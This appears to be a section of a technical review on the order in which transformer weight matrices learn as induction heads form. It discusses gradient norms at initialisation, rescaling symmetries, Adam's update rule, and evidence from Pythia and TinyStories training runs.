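The main rival explanation for small early key and query gradients doesn't involve an induction circuit. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis et al., 2022) analyses attention layers at random initial weights, assuming exactly even attention. It proves that if every position holds the same vector, the gradients of the loss with respect to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are zero. Moving attention between identical vectors leaves their weighted average unchanged, so the loss can't depend on where the head attends. The value matrix can still have a nonzero gradient, because it transforms that average.

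Vectors that are merely similar have a weaker version of the same effect. Suppose the layer has $n$ tokens of dimension $d$, each entry has variance 1, and any two tokens have correlation $\rho$. Noci and colleagues calculated the expected squared norms of the derivatives of the layer's output, $S$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_V}\right\rVert_F^2 = d^2\,\big(1+(n-1)\,\rho\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}\left\lVert\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_Q}\right\rVert_F^2 = d\,(d+n)\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)(1-\rho)^2 .$$

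The formula for $W_K$ is the same as for $W_Q$. With $d = 128$ and $n = 256$, uncorrelated tokens make the query norm about 1.7 times the value norm. At $\rho = 0.5$ the value norm is 13 times the query norm, and at $\rho = 0.9$ it is 88 times the query norm. These formulas do not depend on the task. The gradient of the loss also depends on what the later layers do with $S$, so the ratios are only a guide to the norms in a training log.

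In simulations of deep networks, tokens became more alike from layer to layer. Key and query gradients shrank with depth, while value gradients grew. This could make the output side appear to learn before attention, but it would also give $W_K^2$ a smaller gradient norm than $W_K^1$, the opposite of the top-down order. The effect should be weaker in a two-layer model with random embeddings, whose tokens start nearly orthogonal. Scaling down each layer's contribution to the residual stream keeps tokens distinct even in deep networks.

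Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, extended the result to tokens that differ. They let the spread of the initial attention scores be $b\sqrt{\ln T}$, where $T$ is the sequence length and $b$ sets the scale of the query and key weights. At fixed width and length, they found

$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q}\right\rVert_F^2 \propto b\,q\,(q-p)\Big[(q-p)\,(Y_2 - 2Y_3) + p\,Y_2^2\Big] .$$

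Here $q$ is the average squared length of a token vector and $p$ the average dot product of two different ones, both divided by the dimension. $Y_r$ is the sum of the attention weights after raising each to the power $r$. If all tokens are identical, $p = q$ and the gradient is zero, as Noci and colleagues had proved. The new case is a scale below

$$b_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{q\,(q-p)}} .$$

Attention then spreads over so many tokens that $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ tend to zero as the sequence gets longer, and the gradient vanishes even if the tokens are all different.

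For unrelated tokens with $q = 1$, $b_c$ is about 1.41. In sequences of realistic length, Giorlandino and Goldt expect the change to begin at half that value, 0.71. A common initialisation gives attention scores a standard deviation of 1, which corresponds to $b = 1/\sqrt{\ln T}$. For $T = 256$ this is 0.42, which is below 0.71, so an ordinary transformer starts where key and query gradients are small.

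The formula is exact only for infinitely wide models and infinitely long sequences. It also assumes that each position can attend to the whole sequence, so in a language model, where positions attend only to earlier ones, it holds approximately for the later positions. It applies only at initialisation because the embeddings receive a gradient through the skip connections in the first backward pass, and the resulting update breaks the symmetry the derivation needs. The theory can therefore explain a small key-query norm at step 0, but not the timing of its later rise.

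A one-layer model in the same paper also shows that large gradients are not necessarily useful. Giorlandino and Goldt trained it to fill in hidden words in short stories. The model learned well when its initial query and key weights were small, even though gradients vanish in that range. Gradients do not vanish when the initial weights are large, but the model then learned poorly because its attention locked onto a few arbitrary tokens.

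A gap between value-output and key-query gradient norms at the start of training is weak evidence for the induction account, because the other explanation predicts the same gap for every task.

### Rescaling and separate key and query matrices

A head depends on its value and output matrices only through their product, so multiplying $W_V$ by 4 and dividing $W_O$ by 4 leaves every prediction unchanged. After this rescaling, a given change in the product requires a change in $W_V$ four times as large as before, or a change in $W_O$ a quarter as large. The gradient norm of $W_V$ therefore falls to a quarter and that of $W_O$ quadruples, which changes their ratio by a factor of 16. The same applies to the query and key matrices.

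Kim (2026) proved in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that such rescaling can put a model's heads in any order of gradient norm, provided none of the gradients involved is zero. In one test, Kim ranked a text classifier's heads by gradient norm and removed the lowest-ranked 15%, once in the original units and once after rescaling. The two versions made identical predictions before pruning, but afterward one was 51% accurate and the other 95%.

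Those rescalings were deliberate. Kim found that the paired matrices in eight public models were only slightly out of balance, and that balancing them required factors between 0.84 and 1.08. That would change the ratio of two paired gradient norms by at most a factor of about 1.4, too little to explain a tenfold gap. But these models had finished training, and the question of which matrices learn first concerns the first few hundred or thousand steps.

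Separate key and query matrices cause another problem. If $W = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the merged key-query matrix, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{W_K} L = W_Q\,\nabla_W L, \qquad \nabla_{W_Q} L = W_K\,(\nabla_W L)^\top .$$

Doubling $W_Q$ doubles the gradient of $W_K$, even if the gradient of the merged matrix stays the same. The norm of the key gradient can therefore rise just because the query weights have grown. It also depends on the width of the head, $d_h$. For random query weights of variance $1/d$, the norm of the key gradient is about $\sqrt{d_h/d}$ times that of the merged matrix's gradient, which is 29% for $d = 768$ and $d_h = 64$.

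Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) proved in *Transformative or Conservative?* that gradient flow keeps $W_Q W_Q^\top - W_K W_K^\top$ constant in every head, along with the corresponding difference for the value and output matrices. So $\lVert W_Q\rVert_F^2 - \lVert W_K\rVert_F^2$ is also constant, and an initial imbalance between the norms persists. If the norms start at 2 and 1, the difference of their squares stays at 3. When $\lVert W_K\rVert_F$ reaches 10, $\lVert W_Q\rVert_F$ is about 10.1, and the imbalance hardly matters. It distorts the comparison most at the beginning, when the weights are small.

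Stochastic gradient descent approximately preserves these differences, and weight decay gradually shrinks them. For a simplified version of Adam, Marcotte and colleagues found no such conserved quantities in attention layers larger than the trivial case. Correcting for the imbalance once at the start is therefore not enough under Adam, because the imbalance may change during training.

Two of the remedies Kim tested are easy to apply. One balances each pair of matrices before measuring. The other multiplies each matrix's gradient norm by the norm of its weights, so the scale factors cancel. With either remedy, the head rankings were the same before and after rescaling. Both remove the norms' dependence on the scale factors, but they don't separate the signal from $R$ or from noise.

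### Adam and the size of a gradient

Most transformers train with Adam, which largely removes gradient size from the update. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed it so that multiplying all the gradients of one weight by a constant leaves its steps unchanged. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, made the dependence explicit for the case where Adam averages the gradient and its square over the same number of steps. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, each weight then moves by

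$$-\,\eta\;\frac{\operatorname{sign}(m)}{\sqrt{1 + s^2/m^2}} ,$$

where $m$ is the running average of its gradient and $s^2$ the estimated variance. A weight whose gradient is always one millionth moves by the full step size $\eta$. A weight whose gradient averages 1 with a standard deviation of 10 moves by a tenth of that. The second gradient is a million times larger on average, but the first weight moves ten times as fast because its gradient is consistent.

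Common Adam settings use slightly different averaging times. *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024) gives the general rule that Adam's step is the signed step multiplied by the size of the average gradient and divided by the root mean square gradient.

Orvieto and Gower's experiments suggest that language models perform almost as well when the optimizer ignores gradient size. They trained models with 160 million parameters and tuned each optimizer separately. Perplexity (lower is better) was 21.9 with Adam, 23.2 with an optimizer that uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, and 53.6 with stochastic gradient descent, whose steps are proportional to the gradient.

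Signed steps greatly change the predicted timing. Suppose we train the three-parameter model from zero with signed steps of 0.001 and no noise. $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ start moving one step apart, as they do with ordinary gradient steps, but each then rises by 0.001 per step. They pass 1/2 at steps 500, 501 and 502, however many pairs the context contains. The order is the same as under gradient flow, but without the long delay between $\gamma$ and the other two.

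Noise can bring back part of the delay because it slows the weights whose gradients are least consistent. In the example's first step on $W_O^2$, the noise in a batch of 512 is 13 times the signal, so Adam would on average move a typical entry only about 8% of a full step in the useful direction. How long each matrix takes to learn under Adam therefore depends on the signal-to-noise ratio of its gradient entries, which can't be calculated from the gradient norm alone because the norm combines signal and noise.

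### A measurement that would settle the order

A better test would start with the trigger-token task and a two-layer model, where the target memories are known. One would train the model from random weights with at least ten seeds, saving a checkpoint every few steps until the circuit works. At each checkpoint, one would hold the weights fixed, split tens of thousands of new sequences into two halves, and compute the gradient on each half. Multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the products gives an estimate of $g^2 + \lVert R\rVert_F^2$ that the noise does not inflate.

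The next step is to project each gradient onto the matrix's target memory, built from the model's current embeddings. If the model has separate key and query matrices, one should first compute the gradient of the merged matrix:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t,s} \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{ts}}\; x_t\, x_s^\top ,$$

where $u_{ts}$ is the attention score from position $t$ to position $s$. This gradient does not depend on how the model divides $W$ into two factors. With Adam, one should also project the actual weight updates, because they need not point in the same direction as the gradient.

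Comparing the sizes of these projections across matrices would bring back the problem of units, but one can track each matrix over time and record when its projection becomes reliably positive. The theory predicts that at the start of training the projection is positive for $W_O^2$ in every seed, while for $W_K^2$ and $W_K^1$ its sign is random, so it is positive in about half the seeds. The projection for $W_K^2$ should become positive in all seeds once $W_O^2$ has stored its pairs, and the projection for $W_K^1$ should do so later. With ten seeds, random signs would all be positive about once in a thousand times. It would count against the top-down order if the projection for $W_K^1$ became reliably positive before the one for $W_K^2$, or if both did so while $W_O^2$ was still close to random.

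Repeating the experiment with more seeds can't rule out an effect of the architecture, which would appear in every run. That requires a control task, such as one that keeps the same model, sequence length and trigger tokens but draws a new output token each time a trigger occurs. Earlier occurrences then give no information about the answer, so an induction circuit is useless. If the norms still rise in the same order, induction is not the cause. The projections onto the target memories should stay near zero throughout.

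A last check, which needs no further training, is to replace $W_O^2$ with a random matrix of the same norm at a checkpoint where $W_K^2$ has a clear signal, then recompute the gradients. According to the induction account, the projections for both key-query matrices should lose their consistent sign at once. Similarity between tokens can't explain this loss, because $W_O^2$ acts after both attention layers have read their inputs, so replacing it leaves those inputs unchanged.

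## Evidence from transformers trained on text

No one appears to have published gradient norms for each weight matrix as induction heads form in a language model trained on text, so the top-down prediction has not been tested this way. The indirect evidence comes from a theory of early gradients, records of when each kind of head appears, and experiments that changed the architecture or the training data.

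### What published training logs contain

Several studies record something close to the right quantity. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives separate gradient norms for queries, keys and values at a series of checkpoints, but plots them by token position and averages them over layers. That average hides any difference between $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) records gradient norms for each layer every 50 updates, but does not separate them by matrix. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) computes per-example gradient norms for every layer of a 111-million-parameter model to estimate how noisy the gradient is. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) measures how many directions the gradients span, but not their size.

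*OPEN-1B* (2026) logged the norms of the query, key and value matrices every 100 steps. It highlights that the query and key norms stop growing at 120 to 180 billion tokens, long after induction heads usually form. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) found that weight norms grew more in later layers, especially for queries and keys. One might expect this if later attention layers learn first, but growth over a whole run doesn't show which matrix started moving first, or whether it moved towards its target memory.

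Saved checkpoints could fill part of the gap, because anyone can recompute gradients from saved weights and new text. But Aoyama and colleagues judged Pythia to be the only model family with checkpoints early enough to capture the circuit forming. The first checkpoint of OLMo, another open family, comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late.

Even Pythia's checkpoint schedule is coarse. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) lists the checkpoints for Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model: step 0, the powers of two up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* estimates that induction heads emerge at about step 1,000, based on eight checkpoints per model. Gradients recomputed at the checkpoints from step 1 to step 512 could show how learning starts, but no checkpoints are available between steps 512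 and 1,000.

*Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used the differences between successive Pythia checkpoints to approximate the weight updates. A difference over 1,000 steps would not separate three matrices that started to learn a few hundred steps apart. A new run could avoid this problem by using *Pico* (2025), a toolkit for training and analysing small language models that saves gradients along with its checkpoints and can compute measures for single matrices.

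### Early gradients on natural text

Im and colleagues derived the weights a transformer has early in training when all its matrices are trained together on natural text. Their model can have any number of attention layers but has no feed-forward layers. Layer $l$ has a merged key-query matrix $W^{(l)}$, a value matrix $V^{(l)}$ and learned scores $P^{(l)}$ for relative positions. Tokens enter as one-hot vectors. After the last layer, a trained readout matrix, written $W_U$ here, turns the residual stream into logits. It takes the place of the output embeddings $w_U$ that Bietti and colleagues kept fixed, not of $W_O^2$.

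After $s$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ from zero or very small random weights, the leading terms are

$$W_U \approx s\eta\,\bar B, \qquad V^{(l)} \approx \binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^\top \bar B^\top, \qquad W^{(l)} \approx \Big(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\Big)\eta^4\,\bar Q .$$

The position scores $P^{(l)}$ grow with the same coefficient as $W^{(l)}$. The three other matrices on the right are statistics of the text:

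- $\bar B$ holds the bigrams. Its entry for "$j$ follows $i$" is $p(i)\,\big(p(j|i) - 1/N\big)$, where $N$ is the vocabulary size. This is exactly what the feed-forward matrix $W_F$ stores at its first step in the trigger-token task.
- $\bar\Phi$ records how often each token appears somewhere in the text before another, minus an average. In simple stories, for instance, it links "fish" with "pond".
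- $\bar Q$ pairs a query token with the context tokens that would help predict what comes next, given what the value and readout matrices have learned so far.

The powers of $\eta$ follow from the chain rule. If everything starts at zero, only $W_U$ can change at the first step. The gradient of $V^{(l)}$ contains $W_U$, so $V^{(l)}$ changes at the second step. The gradient of $W^{(l)}$ contains both $W_U$ and $V^{(l)}$, whose sizes after $s$ steps are about $s\eta$ and $(s\eta)^2/2$. Their product is $(s\eta)^3/2$, and summing the updates over the steps gives $(s\eta)^4/8$. After five steps of size 0.005, the coefficients for $W_U$, $V^{(l)}$ and $W^{(l)}$ are 0.025, 0.00025 and 0.00000002.

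The output side therefore learns before attention on real text too, even without a schedule or frozen matrices. But the formula for $W^{(l)}$ is the same in every layer, so the theorem implies that the two key-query matrices learn together. The first layer can learn without the second having learned already because the first layer's output also reaches the readout directly, a route that the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues omits.

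One can still look for the top-down order in the terms that build an induction circuit. The general gradient formula of Im and colleagues gives a rough count of the powers of $s\eta$ in each term when two layers start at zero. The part of $W^{(2)}$ that matches a query with a token copied by the first layer has a gradient with one extra factor of $V^{(1)}$, so it grows as $(s\eta)^6$. The part of the first layer's update that comes through the second layer's attention scores contains $W_U$, $V^{(2)}$, $W^{(2)}$ and $V^{(1)}$, and grows no faster than $(s\eta)^{10}$. By this count, $W_K^2$ begins to form its part of the circuit first, as the theory predicts. But both terms are much smaller than the $(s\eta)^4$ term that both layers share, so a log of gradient norms would show the two key-query matrices rising together.

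### How well the formulas match trained weights

Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and sequences of 200 tokens. They measured the cosine similarity between each learned matrix and its predicted form, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. With a step size of 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for every type of matrix over 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 updates. The theorem covers only the first five updates at this step size.

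With a step size ten times larger, the similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. Over those 100 passes, the loss fell from 8.00, the value for guessing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35. For the key-query matrices, these measurements are better evidence than the theorem, because the theorem's error bound at the smaller step size is more than a hundred times larger than its leading term.

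Cosine similarity ignores size, so it tests the directions and not the powers of $\eta$. A second experiment comes closer to testing the sizes. Starting from the model with a loss of 5.349, they removed the leading term from one matrix at a time:

| Leading term removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.349 |
| One key-query matrix | 5.350 to 5.361 |
| One value matrix | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| Readout matrix | 8.287 |

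The ranking matches the predicted sizes. Removing the readout's leading term made the model perform worse than guessing, while removing the key-query terms had little effect, even after 100 passes.

They also compared the formulas with Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model. Early in training, token similarities computed from its attention weights agreed closely with $\bar Q$ in every layer except the first. Among the individual heads they examined in layers 2, 13 and 24, those in layer 2 took longest to approach the predicted form. This is consistent with later attention layers learning sooner. But $\bar Q$ describes general associations between words, and the theorem predicts the same timing in every layer, so the delay is only weak evidence for the top-down account of induction.

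### The phase change and smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues gave the first detailed record of induction heads forming in language models, using 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The loss at the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) before the phase change and by about 0.4 nats afterwards. Models with at least two layers showed this jump and a bump in the training loss, while one-layer models showed neither. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with the jump.

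"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" used only about 15 training snapshots of each large model, too few to order the events inside the transition. The paper also raises the possibility that the transition is when a model learns to connect its layers through the residual stream, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms at once.

A change to the architecture gave more direct evidence. In their "smeared key" models, every head has a trainable number $c$ between 0 and 1 that mixes each key with the one before it:

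$$\tilde k_t = c\,k_t + (1-c)\,k_{t-1} .$$

If $c$ is close to 0, the key at B's position in the sequence A B ... A is nearly the key for A. The query for the second A then matches the key at B's position without a previous-token head. As expected, one-layer models with smeared keys acquired in-context learning. In deeper models, the transition came earlier than usual.

The gradient formula for $W_K^2$ predicts this speed-up. At position $t$, an untrained first layer gives the previous token's tag a weight of only $1/t$. Smearing with $c = 1/2$ gives the previous token's key a weight of 1/2. At position 128 that is 64 times as large, so the matrix that does the matching has a much stronger signal to learn from.

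The result shows that the second layer normally can't learn its part of the circuit until the first layer has learned its own, but it doesn't show that $W_K^1$ is the bottleneck. With smeared keys, the model also doesn't need to learn to copy the previous token through the first layer's value and output matrices, or to read that copy. In the clamping experiments by Singh and colleagues, attention to the previous token barely helped on its own, while a complete first layer shortened the transition considerably. An earlier transition also doesn't reveal the usual order of learning, because supplying a necessary part from the start should make the circuit form sooner whether that part is normally learned first or last.

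### Previous-token heads appear first

To see when each head appears, one needs frequent measurements during a single run. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text. They divided training into stages without looking at the heads. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how many ways there are to change the weights slightly without raising the loss. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of a minimum, then for small $\epsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors,

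$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. A lower $\lambda$ means more such freedom. They placed the stage boundaries where the estimated $\lambda$ levelled off, and other random seeds gave similar divisions. The first four stages were:

| Stage | Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Positions become useful; predictions of common three- and four-token sequences improve |
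| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token scores rise in two first-layer heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Those scores keep rising; induction scores rise in two second-layer heads; in-context learning improves |

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), a follow-up on models of the same kind, uses the same stages. It describes previous-token heads as developing in LM3 and induction heads as developing in LM4.

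Larger models show a similar sequence, though less clearly. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained four small Pythia models with frequent checkpoints. For each model, they chose one window of steps that covered the formation of a previous-token head and another that covered the formation of an induction head. In the 14-million-parameter model, the window was steps 0–1,199 for the previous-token head and 1,000–1,999 for the induction head. In the models with 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, both windows started at step 0, and the previous-token window ended 100 steps sooner. These 100-step differences are weak evidence of which head forms first, because the researchers rounded the windows to 100 steps and chose them to locate useful data.

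The top-down order seems to predict the opposite, since it has $W_K^1$ learning last. There are two replies.

Attention scores don't show when the weights start to move. The induction head depends on the previous-token information that the first layer adds, so previous-token attention tends to rise first, regardless of which key-query matrix started learning first. In the item-label model with 50 pairs, the match in the second layer's weights emerges first, but at time 6,150 about 70% of the last label's attention is already on its own item, while only 14% of the query's attention is on the right label.

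This explains the sequence but not the size of the gap. In the item-label model, the two attention scores pass 50% with a gap of less than 1% of the time elapsed. In the run by Hoogland and colleagues, the previous-token scores rose throughout LM3, before the induction scores rose sharply. LM3 lasted 2,000 steps, almost a quarter of the training up to the end of that stage.

The other reply, which explains such a long lead, is that a previous-token head is useful in ordinary text even without an induction head. The last two tokens predict the next one better than the last token alone, and the first layer can send what it copies straight to the readout. During LM2, performance on three- and four-token sequences improves and previous-token attention rises slightly, which fits this explanation. This use gives $W_K^1$ a gradient that doesn't depend on $W_K^2$, as in the formulas of Im and colleagues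 and the Markov-chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues.

The second reply narrows the top-down claim to the part of the first layer's gradient that comes through the induction head, and attention scores can't isolate that part.

Hoogland and colleagues also found a change in the weights that fits the top-down account. During LM2, well before the induction scores rose, the heads that would later form the circuit began to compose, meaning that the second-layer heads used the same residual stream directions that the first-layer heads wrote to. This could mean that $W_K^2$ was already learning to match tags from first-layer heads that were still mostly unfocused. However, changes in the first layer's value and output matrices could have the same effect, so the finding doesn't establish which matrix changed.

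### Which training text builds the heads

Chen and colleagues used their Pythia runs to find the training samples that strengthen each head. For a sample $z$ with loss $L(z)$, they estimated an influence score

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla f ,$$

where $f$ measures how well the head works and $H$ is an approximation to the curvature of the loss. All the gradients are with respect to the head's own weights. A positive score means that training on $z$ should improve the head. For induction heads, $f$ was the amount that the head adds to the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences. For previous-token heads, it was the average attention to the previous token.

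They also derived the form of the key-query gradient in a simplified case where $f$ is the logarithm of the attention that position $t$ gives to the correct position $j^*$. For a merged key-query matrix $W$, it becomes

$$\nabla_W f \propto x_t\,\Big(x_{j^*} - \sum_{j\le t} \alpha_{tj}\, x_j\Big)^\top .$$

This is a single outer product of the query and the difference between the correct position's stream and the average stream weighted by current attention. The gradient of $W_K^2$ in the trigger-token task is a sum of similar outer products, each with an additional weight that depends on $W_O^2$. That weight is missing here because $f$ rewards attention directly. The formula therefore shows which way $W_K^2$ should move, but it doesn't show whether $W_O^2$ must be learned first.

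They scored every training sequence in each window, about 700,000 to 1.2 million per head. The top 10% of samples contributed up to half of the total influence. For induction heads, the top samples were highly repetitive: XML and LaTeX markup, program code, database records and even meaningless repeated strings. Samples that scored high for one induction head usually scored high for the others too, but less often for other kinds of heads.

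To test whether these samples mattered, the researchers retrained the models. Ignoring the gradients of the top samples, at most about 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating the samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores either way, so the samples mainly changed how fast they formed. In-context learning rose and fell with the induction scores.

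They also had a language model extract patterns from the top samples of the smallest Pythia model and write programs that generated similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores at the end of the training window by 10% to 16% in all four models. For OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they only traced influential samples, because retraining would have taken too much compute.

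The effect of repetition agrees with the theory, in which extra copies of the relevant pair strengthen the gradient for every part of the circuit. The timing of the influential samples also agrees with it, since they were spread evenly over training and didn't cluster at the jump. When the researchers replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400–1,500 with ones from earlier or later steps, these also worked better than random samples. The induction score kept rising even when they ignored 95% of the samples in a window. As in the item-label model, the transition can therefore be abrupt without a sudden change in the data.

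None of this shows which matrix learns first. The influence score covers only a head's own weights, so it leaves out how a sample helps an induction head by improving the previous-token head below it. But the method is close to the measurement needed. Apart from the curvature term, the score projects the training gradient onto the direction that improves the head, much as the gradient signal projects it onto a target memory. For induction heads, Chen and colleagues computed one score for the query and key matrices together, one for the value matrix and one for the output matrix, then added the three. Keeping these scores separate, and averaging each over all the samples at successive checkpoints, would estimate when each part of the head starts to receive a useful gradient.
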